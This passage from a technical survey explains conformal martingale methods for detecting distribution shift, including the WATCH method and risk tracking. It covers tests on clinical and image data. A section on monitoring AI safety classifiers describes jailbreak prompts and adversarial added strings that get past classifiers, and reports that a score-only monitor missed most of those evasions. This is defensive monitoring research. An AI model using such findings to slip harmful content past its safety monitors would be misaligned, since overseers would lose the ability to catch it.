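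The conditional martingale does better than this because it adjusts its bet and sets small bets to zero. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, its median log wealth was between −1 and 0 when the shift came, so it had little lost wealth to recover. It was still slow to respond, because after a long quiet period its learning rule takes many observations to move the bet away from zero.

Liu and colleagues replaced the learning rule with an investment problem. The gambler divides the wealth among three assets:

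- Cash keeps its value.
- The "up" asset pays what the largest allowed bet on large p-values would pay, after the penalty.
- The "down" asset does the same for small p-values.

A bet of 0.3 on large p-values is the same as putting 30% of the wealth into the up asset and keeping 70% in cash. A portfolio's return is a weighted average, so the method does not need the conditional martingale's smoothing constant.

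A portfolio that holds both risky assets incurs the penalty on both bets, even though they partly cancel. With 40% in the up asset, 10% in the down asset and the rest in cash, a p-value of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.19, whereas the equivalent net bet of 0.3 would multiply it by 1.20. Liu and colleagues therefore use the portfolio only to choose the net bet, then compute the test's wealth from that bet.

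To choose the portfolio, they use Thomas Cover's universal portfolio of 1991, which spreads the money over every possible fixed division among the three assets and lets the successful ones grow. After $m$ observations its wealth is at least $1/(2m+1)$ times that of the best fixed division, and it has no settings to tune. They start a new universal portfolio at every observation with a share

$$\pi_k = \log 2\left(\frac{1}{\log(k+1)} - \frac{1}{\log(k+2)}\right),$$

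which falls at nearly the same rate as the default weights of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas. The user chooses only $\alpha$ and $\delta$, and the false-alarm guarantee is the same as for the conditional martingale.

The expected delay is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha) + \log(1/\Delta) + \log T}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the shift in the average p-value minus the penalty. The constants are large. For the rise of one standard deviation after 4,000 observations, the full bound is about 15,700 observations, but the measured median was 54.

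### Experiments on synthetic data and photographs

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the conditional martingale and with a martingale that uses a growing calibration set. The table gives median delays over 100 runs at $\alpha = 0.05$. The tests with sudden changes used 1,000 calibration scores, and the test with a gradual change used 2,000.

| Change in the mean | Ordinary observations first | Restarted portfolio | Conditional martingale | Growing calibration set |
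|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| Rises by 1 | 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| Rises by 1 | 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| Rises by 2 | 0 | 12 | 11 | 17 |
| Rises by 2 | 4,000 | 30 | 122 | 141 |
| Rises by 0.015 per observation | 0 | 65 | 64 | 67 |
| Rises by 0.015 per observation | 4,000 | 88 | 179 | 197 |

The restarted portfolio and the conditional martingale perform almost equally on immediate shifts, so the advantage of restarting comes entirely from late ones. There is still some room for improvement, because a gambler who knew the time of the shift and the best constant bet would detect the rise of 1 after a median of 11 observations.

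The results were similar on ImageNet-C, the collection of corrupted photographs, with the entropy of a classifier's output as the score. With 1,000 calibration scores and a shift after 8,000 clean photographs, the restarted portfolio had a median delay of 51 photographs, compared with 245 for the conditional martingale. It detected 82% of the shifts within 100 photographs, while the other two methods detected none that quickly. The gains were smallest on digital corruptions, which were the hardest for every method.

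On 1,100 simulated streams of 4,500 ordinary observations, with calibration sets of 10 to 5,000 scores, the restarted portfolio raised two false alarms and the conditional martingale raised three.

The method requires a lot of computation because the monitor has to track every portfolio started so far. Computed directly, this takes time proportional to $T^3$ for $T$ observations. Liu and colleagues found an algorithm, based on the fast Fourier transform, that takes time proportional to $T^2 \log T$. For 12,000 observations it needed 43 seconds instead of 242, but 7.8 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.8. They estimate that a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory could handle about 20,000 observations, or less than 17 minutes of video from the braking car's camera. The computation also comes in bursts, so a single frame can take far longer than average to process.

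A version that needs less computation could follow a fixed grid of portfolios, with a small, constant amount of work per observation. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold, because it does not depend on how the gambler chooses the bets, but the bound on the delay would need a new proof.

### Why the logarithm is unavoidable

Liu and colleagues also proved that any detector with a limited probability of false alarm must slow down at least logarithmically, even if it knows both distributions. For large $T$, some change time between $T$ and $2T$ has an expected delay of at least about

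$$\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{4D}\,\log\frac{T}{\alpha}.$$

To see why, suppose a detector has a good chance $q$ of sounding an alarm within $d$ observations of any change in that range. Divide the range into $T/d$ windows of length $d$. Without a shift, the chances of an alarm in each window add up to at most $\alpha$, so at least one window has an alarm chance of at most $\alpha d/T$. With $T = 10{,}000$, $d = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, there are 200 windows, and at least one has an alarm chance of at most 0.025%.

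If the change comes at the start of that window, the chance of an alarm there must rise from $\alpha d/T$ to $q$. Only the $d$ observations in the window can bring this about, and each carries an average of $D$ units of evidence. This requires

$$dD \ge q\,\log\frac{T}{\alpha d} - \log 2,$$

so $d$ has to grow with $\log T$. A detector that controls only the average run length escapes the argument, because its chance of a false alarm can be the same in every window.

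### Predictive rank martingales after a delay

The predictive rank martingale of Kuang and Xia has no restarts, and its proven delay grows faster than the logarithm. After $T$ ordinary observations, the delay is at most of the order of

$$r + \sqrt{T r}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\Delta_h^2}\,\log\frac{e\,(T+1)}{\alpha\beta\,|\Delta_h|},$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha-\beta$. Here $\Delta_h$ is the average of the chosen feature after the shift, and $\beta$ is the tolerated chance of a late alarm. The calibration set must also be at least of the order of $r$, so it has to grow slowly with the length of the quiet period.

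This is only an upper bound, but the simulations are consistent with it. When the mean rose by 2, the order feature took 27 observations to detect 80% of changes that occurred at observation 200, and 113 to detect 80% of those that occurred at observation 4,000. The delay was therefore 4.2 times as long after a quiet period 20 times as long, which is close to the square root of 20. Over the same range, the median delay of Liu and colleagues' restarted portfolio rose only from 23 to 30 observations.

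Restarting would be valid for predictive rank martingales too, because their bets are fair whenever the gambler starts.

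## Monitoring deployed models and telling harmful shifts from harmless ones, 2021 to 2026

A valid conformal alarm is evidence that the data have changed, but not that the model performs worse. In 2020, for example, Cai and Koutsoukos's detectors raised alarms on painted roads whether or not the car crashed. Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones requires information about the model's errors, which usually requires someone to supply the correct labels.

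### Tracking the error rate directly

In 2021, Podkopaev and Ramdas published *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, which includes an example where the effect of a shift on the error rate can be calculated exactly. The data form two overlapping normal clusters, one for each class, with centres two standard deviations apart. The classifier is optimal for data in which 25% of observations belong to class 1, and its error rate on such data is 12.7%. If the clusters stay where they are but class 1's share rises to 75%, the error rate rises to 26.0%. If the share instead falls to 10%, the error rate drops to 8.7%.

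Podkopaev and Ramdas ran conformal martingales on two streams in which the share of class 1 rose slowly, from 10% to 45% in one and from 50% to 85% in the other. The average error rate works out to 13.4% in the first stream and 24.0% in the second. The martingales behaved much the same in both, even though the nonconformity score used the true labels. Each martingale compared its stream with that stream's own past, and the error rate rose by 9.3 percentage points in both.

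The martingales also missed many sudden shifts, partly because they had no separate calibration set. A calibration set would help detect those shifts, but the alarm would still not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Any lasting difference from the calibration data could trigger it, including a fall in the error rate.

The alternative that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose is to test the model's risk, meaning its expected loss. For a classifier, the loss can be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, which makes the risk equal to the error rate. The procedure is:

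1. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$, such as an increase of 5 percentage points in the error rate.
2. From a labelled sample of ordinary data, compute an upper confidence bound $U$ on the ordinary risk. The bound may fail with probability at most $\delta/2$.
3. As live labels arrive, keep updating a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the live risk. The probability that this bound is ever too high must be at most $\delta/2$.
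4. Sound the alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

If the live risk is within the tolerance, the alarm can sound only if one of the two bounds has failed, so the probability of a false alarm is at most $\delta$. The lower bound can be built from bets. For each possible value of the risk, a gambler bets that the true risk is higher, and the bound excludes that value once the gambler's wealth from those bets reaches $2/\delta$. This version assumes that the live risk stays constant, but a different bound covers the average risk since monitoring began if the risk drifts.

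In one test, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was given distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, though to a person it is arguably the mildest distortion. In another test, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph under three levels of artificial fog. Only the heaviest fog consistently made the sets miss the true label at more than 5 percentage points above the allowed rate.

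### The price of using labels

The test requires true labels, although they can arrive late or in batches. Labels for only some of the inputs are enough if those inputs are representative. If a hospital confirms diagnoses only for patients its model flags, the test tracks the error rate among those patients but does not measure how often the model misses a case.

The loss must also be bounded, because otherwise a few rare, enormous losses could dominate the risk without showing up in any sample. Uncertainty about the ordinary risk widens the tolerance in practice. With 1,000 labelled ordinary observations in the two-cluster example, $U$ is about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate, so the test would typically never detect an increase of 6 points, even though it exceeds the 5-point tolerance.

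Averaging over the whole stream makes late changes slow to detect. Suppose the share of class 1 jumps from 25% to 75% after 1,000 ordinary observations. The average error rate since the start would take about 1,300 more observations to rise by 7.5 points, even if the monitor could measure it exactly. Starting a new test at every observation avoids this delay, but it bounds only the average run length before a false alarm, and the monitor has to update a growing number of tests.

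### Ranking within each label

*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) distinguishes label shift from concept shift but does not measure the harm either causes. In a label shift, the proportions of the labels change, as when a flu epidemic raises the proportion of patients with flu. In a concept shift, as Vovk uses the term, the distribution of inputs for a given label changes, as when a new strain of flu causes different symptoms.

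The test for concept shift ranks each observation only among those with the same label. With $y_i$ for the label of observation $i$, the p-value is

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : y_i = y_n,\ s_i > s_n\} + U_n\,\#\{i \le n : y_i = y_n,\ s_i = s_n\}}{\#\{i \le n : y_i = y_n\}}.$$

These p-values are independent and uniform as long as observations with the same label are exchangeable. The labels can follow any pattern. In Vovk's example of handwritten English, a "u" nearly always follows a "q", but the copies of each letter may still be exchangeable.

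A second martingale can bet using scores that depend only on the label. Vovk proved that if the observations are exchangeable and each martingale breaks ties with its own random numbers, the p-values of the two martingales are all independent of one another. The product of the two martingales is therefore also a test martingale, and its log wealth is the sum of the evidence for concept shift and the evidence for label shift. In preliminary results on the US postal digits, such a product grew much larger than the best earlier martingale, which ended above $10^{18}$.

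In the two-cluster example, the concept-shift martingale would not respond to the rise in class 1 from 25% to 75%, even though the error rate doubles, because the clusters have not moved. This can be reasonable because a classifier's detection rate and false-positive rate are each calculated within one true class, so they stay the same under a pure label shift. An operator can often move the decision threshold instead of retraining the model. The martingale needs a label for every observation it ranks, and it applies only to problems with a limited number of labels.

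### WATCH: adjusting for a change in the inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines concept shift as a change in the labels that go with a given input, and covariate shift as a change in the inputs alone. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients' records. If more young adults arrive, the model may become more accurate, since their risk is lower and easier to predict. The predictions may become dangerous if patients arrive who are much older than any in the training data, or if a new microbe causes especially severe illness in children.

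The method absorbs mild covariate shifts by giving more weight to calibration observations that resemble the new inputs. Let $w(x)$ be the density ratio, which is how common an input $x$ is now divided by how common it was before. With the new observation as number $n+1$, the weighted p-value is

$$p = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \tilde w_i\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_{n+1}\} + U\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_{n+1}\}\bigr), \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} w(x_j)}.$$

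The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Equal weights give the usual randomised p-value.

Suppose a large calibration set is half young patients and half old, and the score is the size of the prediction error. The error exceeds 3 for 10% of the young patients and 50% of the old ones, or 30% overall. If 80% of new patients are young, only 18% of them have errors above 3. An unweighted p-value would be below 0.30 only 18% of the time, so a martingale could grow by betting against small p-values, even though the model has become more accurate. The correct weights are $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ for young patients and $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ for old ones. With these weights, an error of 3 gets a p-value of 0.18, which matches the share of new patients with errors above 3.

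The full procedure runs two martingales side by side:

1. The main martingale scores each observation by the model's error on it, with equal weights at first. A second martingale looks only at the inputs, scoring them by their distance to the nearest neighbours.
2. When the input martingale passes a set level, the monitor freezes the calibration set and starts estimating density ratios. It trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converts its output into weights, updating them as more inputs arrive.
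3. The main martingale continues with weighted p-values, and the alarm sounds when its wealth reaches $1/\alpha$.
4. If the main martingale raises an alarm and the input martingale has stayed low, the diagnosis is a concept shift. If both have detected a change, the diagnosis is a covariate shift too extreme to adjust for. If only the input martingale has grown, the shift counts as harmless.

Like the risk test, the main martingale needs labels. The diagnosis can also be wrong, because a concept shift that coincides with a mild change in the inputs would raise both martingales and look like an extreme covariate shift.

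The p-value becomes uninformative when an input is far outside the calibration data. If every calibration patient is under 40 and the next one is 80, the new patient gets almost all the weight, and the p-value is roughly the random number $U$. Prinster and colleagues therefore set $U$ to zero when the new observation's own weight reaches a chosen level, such as 10%. This makes the p-value small and triggers the alarm sooner, but it also deliberately makes the p-values non-uniform, so the usual false-alarm bound no longer applies.

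### What the WATCH guarantee assumes

With exact weights, the proof works backwards in time like the one for ordinary conformal p-values, but it also requires that each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The first four versions of the paper omitted this condition. Prinster and colleagues found the gap when they used Claude Opus 5 to review their theory, and the fifth version gives a counterexample with three coin tosses.

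The first two tosses are fair. If they differ, the third repeats the second, and if they agree, the third is also fair. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but if the second is below 0.5, the third p-value has a mean of $5/12$ instead of $1/2$. A gambler who then bets on a small third p-value has an expected gain of 8.3%. The correction does not affect the covariate-shift test, because the observations there are independent.

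After the calibration set is frozen, the p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration scores. The theorem directly covers only the first of them. To cover the rest, Prinster and colleagues expand the null hypothesis to include the assumption that the calibration scores match the true score distribution exactly. No finite set of scores can match a continuous distribution exactly, so a false alarm caused by an unlucky calibration set would formally count as a correct rejection.

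The null hypothesis also includes the assumption that the density ratios are right. Suppose the estimate in the sepsis example puts the proportion of young patients at 60% instead of 80%. An error of 3 then gets a p-value of 0.26, though only 18% of new patients have larger errors. A fair bet could multiply wealth by 0.69 when the p-value is below 0.26 and by 1.11 otherwise. Log wealth would grow by 0.018 per patient, so wealth would typically reach 100 after about 260 patients. Without weights, the best bet of this kind would take about 120. The poor weights delay the unnecessary alarm but don't prevent it. An estimate that gives too much weight to patients who always had large errors can instead hide real harm.

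Prinster and colleagues illustrate the first kind of error with simulated data on which logistic regression could not separate old inputs from new ones. The monitor raised an alarm even though the prediction intervals covered the true label more often than before. A neural network estimated the weights well enough to avoid the alarm.

Density ratios are especially hard to estimate from inputs with many features. Leong tried to reweight the calibration data of four classifiers that flag harmful prompts, using the classifiers' internal representations of 768 to 4,096 numbers. For three of them, a logistic regression separated the calibration data from the new data so perfectly that every calibration weight fell to the lowest value allowed. Because the weights were all equal, they adjusted almost nothing, and no error message appeared.

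Compressing the representations to 32 numbers helped when the new prompts were jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's safety rules. For the classifier Llama Guard 3, the share of prediction sets that contained the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, close to the target of 90%. But the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the mix of labels had changed along with the inputs.

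### How well WATCH worked

Prinster and colleagues used three real datasets, on medical spending (33,005 records), bicycle hire (17,379) and superconducting materials (21,263). In one test, the medical data shifted towards younger and better-educated people after 500 live observations, but the prediction intervals still met their 90% target. On average over 200 runs, an ordinary conformal martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, while the weighted one did not and also narrowed the intervals.

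Harmful shifts were created by changing the labels in a way that depended on the inputs, starting 100 observations after deployment. The table gives the mean detection delay for three monitors, each with a nominal false-alarm probability of 1%.

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary conformal martingale | Risk test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 114.8 | 475.2 |
| Bicycle hire | 190.0 | 192.4 | 607.7 |
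| Superconductors | 173.2 | 169.7 | 813.1 |

Weighting neither helped nor hurt detection of concept shifts. The risk test took three to five times as long to detect them, partly because it used only whether each interval missed the true label, not the size of the error. Unlike the ordinary martingale, the risk test has a guarantee for harmless shifts.

The difference nearly disappeared when the monitors controlled the average run length instead. The Shiryaev–Roberts version of WATCH took 102 observations on the medical data, and the restarted risk test took 111. Both took about 155 on the bicycle data. But the risk test needed 80 to 220 seconds of computing time per run, while WATCH needed less than one second.

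On corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary martingale. It missed slightly more shifts when the corruption was mild and slightly fewer when it was severe. The experimenters chose to count mild corruption mixed with clean images as harmless and stronger corruption as harmful.

### Monitoring safety classifiers

Leong tested monitors for settings where labels rarely arrive in time. A safety classifier gives each prompt sent to a language model a probability of being unsafe, and the monitor uses only these scores. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five altered collections, including paraphrased harmful prompts, jailbreaks, and harmful prompts with a string of characters added to fool a classifier. Combining four classifiers, five collections, two window lengths and 20 repetitions gave 800 streams.

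The baseline monitor compares the last 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_x \bigl|\hat F_{\text{recent}}(x) - \hat F_{\text{reference}}(x)\bigr|,$$

where each $\hat F(x)$ is the fraction of scores at or below $x$. The alarm sounds when $D$ passes a threshold set on 50 streams without a shift.

All 800 streams eventually triggered an alarm. In 694 of them (86.8%), the alarm came after the shift and a matching stream without a shift triggered none. The mean delay in those cases was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The table shows the results by classifier, with delays averaged over both windows.

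| Classifier | False alarms | Delay, paraphrased prompts | Delay, added strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 28.4 | 36.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 69.6 | 27.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 85.6 | 27.7 |

One of the 50 streams used to set the threshold contained the same 500 prompts as the test streams without a shift, so the false-alarm rates are not an independent check.

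Leong states that these detections indicate change, not harm. When harmful prompts replace harmless ones, a classifier that works perfectly gives higher scores, and the monitor raises an alarm. In one of the five collections, software cut off the prompts after 1,000 characters, leaving only harmless introductory text in 200 of the 300. The monitor also detected that shift.

The reverse case, in which the monitor misses harmful prompts, is more worrying. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts with added strings that had caused DeBERTa to wrongly give them low scores. These scores resembled those of ordinary safe prompts, and the monitor missed them in 38 of 40 trials. The sample is small, and the cut-off removed the added string from four of the prompts, but the result is easy to explain because a monitor that uses only a classifier's scores cannot detect mistakes that leave those scores looking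 normal.

### A carefully limited claim

The second monitor in the study, the scan martingale, runs the 50 most recently started martingales at once. It bets on unusually high or low scores, multiplying wealth by $0.3\,p^{-0.7}$, where $p$ is the two-sided p-value. With 500 calibration scores, $p$ is never below $2/501$. A single score can therefore multiply wealth by at most about 14, so reaching the alarm threshold of 1,000 takes at least three extreme scores.

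Leong has no proof that reusing one frozen calibration set is harmless, so the paper calls the 5% false-alarm level nominal and also reports measured rates. The highest measured rate was two false alarms in 200 streams, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6% at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to streams like those in the test, which reused the calibration scores. To estimate the rate for a real deployment, an operator would need fresh, representative traffic in streams as long as the intended monitoring period.

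Leong also claims no detection advantage for the scan martingale. In one simulation, shifted prompts gradually rose to 20% of DeBERTa's traffic, and the martingale detected 93% of the shifts, compared with 67% to 87% for the baseline. With simulated scores instead of recorded ones, the martingale detected 80% and the baseline 100%. For Llama Guard 3, the martingale detected 13% and the baseline 97%. The martingale's remaining benefit is the convenience of using one threshold for every classifier.

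An earlier version of the paper reported that another betting test detected weak shifts better than the baseline. When shifted prompts made up 30% of the traffic, the betting test detected all ten and the baseline only four. But the betting test had used 500 reference scores and the baseline only 100. With 500 scores, the baseline also detected all ten, after an average of 71.5 prompts instead of 122.6, and Leong withdrew the claim.

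### Open-source software

Hennhöfer and colleagues wrote nonconform, a Python package that turns the scores of existing anomaly detectors into conformal p-values. It works with scikit-learn, PyOD and custom detectors. The user can split the data into training and calibration sets, or calibrate a detector that is already in use. For small data sets, the package can reuse the same observations for training and calibration through cross-validation or bootstrap resampling. This gives finer p-values, but loses the exact guarantee that separate training and calibration sets provide.

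The package also includes the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for picking out anomalies from a batch. In a demonstration on the space shuttle data with 1,000 calibration observations, the target was for at most 20% of the flagged observations to be false alarms. The actual share was 18%, and the detector found 99% of the anomalies.

Another Python package, crepes, adds conformal prediction to existing classifiers and regression models. It produces p-values, prediction sets and intervals. It can also calibrate each class separately, comparing each example only with others of the same class, as Vovk's concept-shift test does.

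With either package, the user has to supply data that represent normal operation and judge whether new observations are exchangeable with them. Camera frames and hourly electricity readings usually are not, but the software still returns p-values for them.
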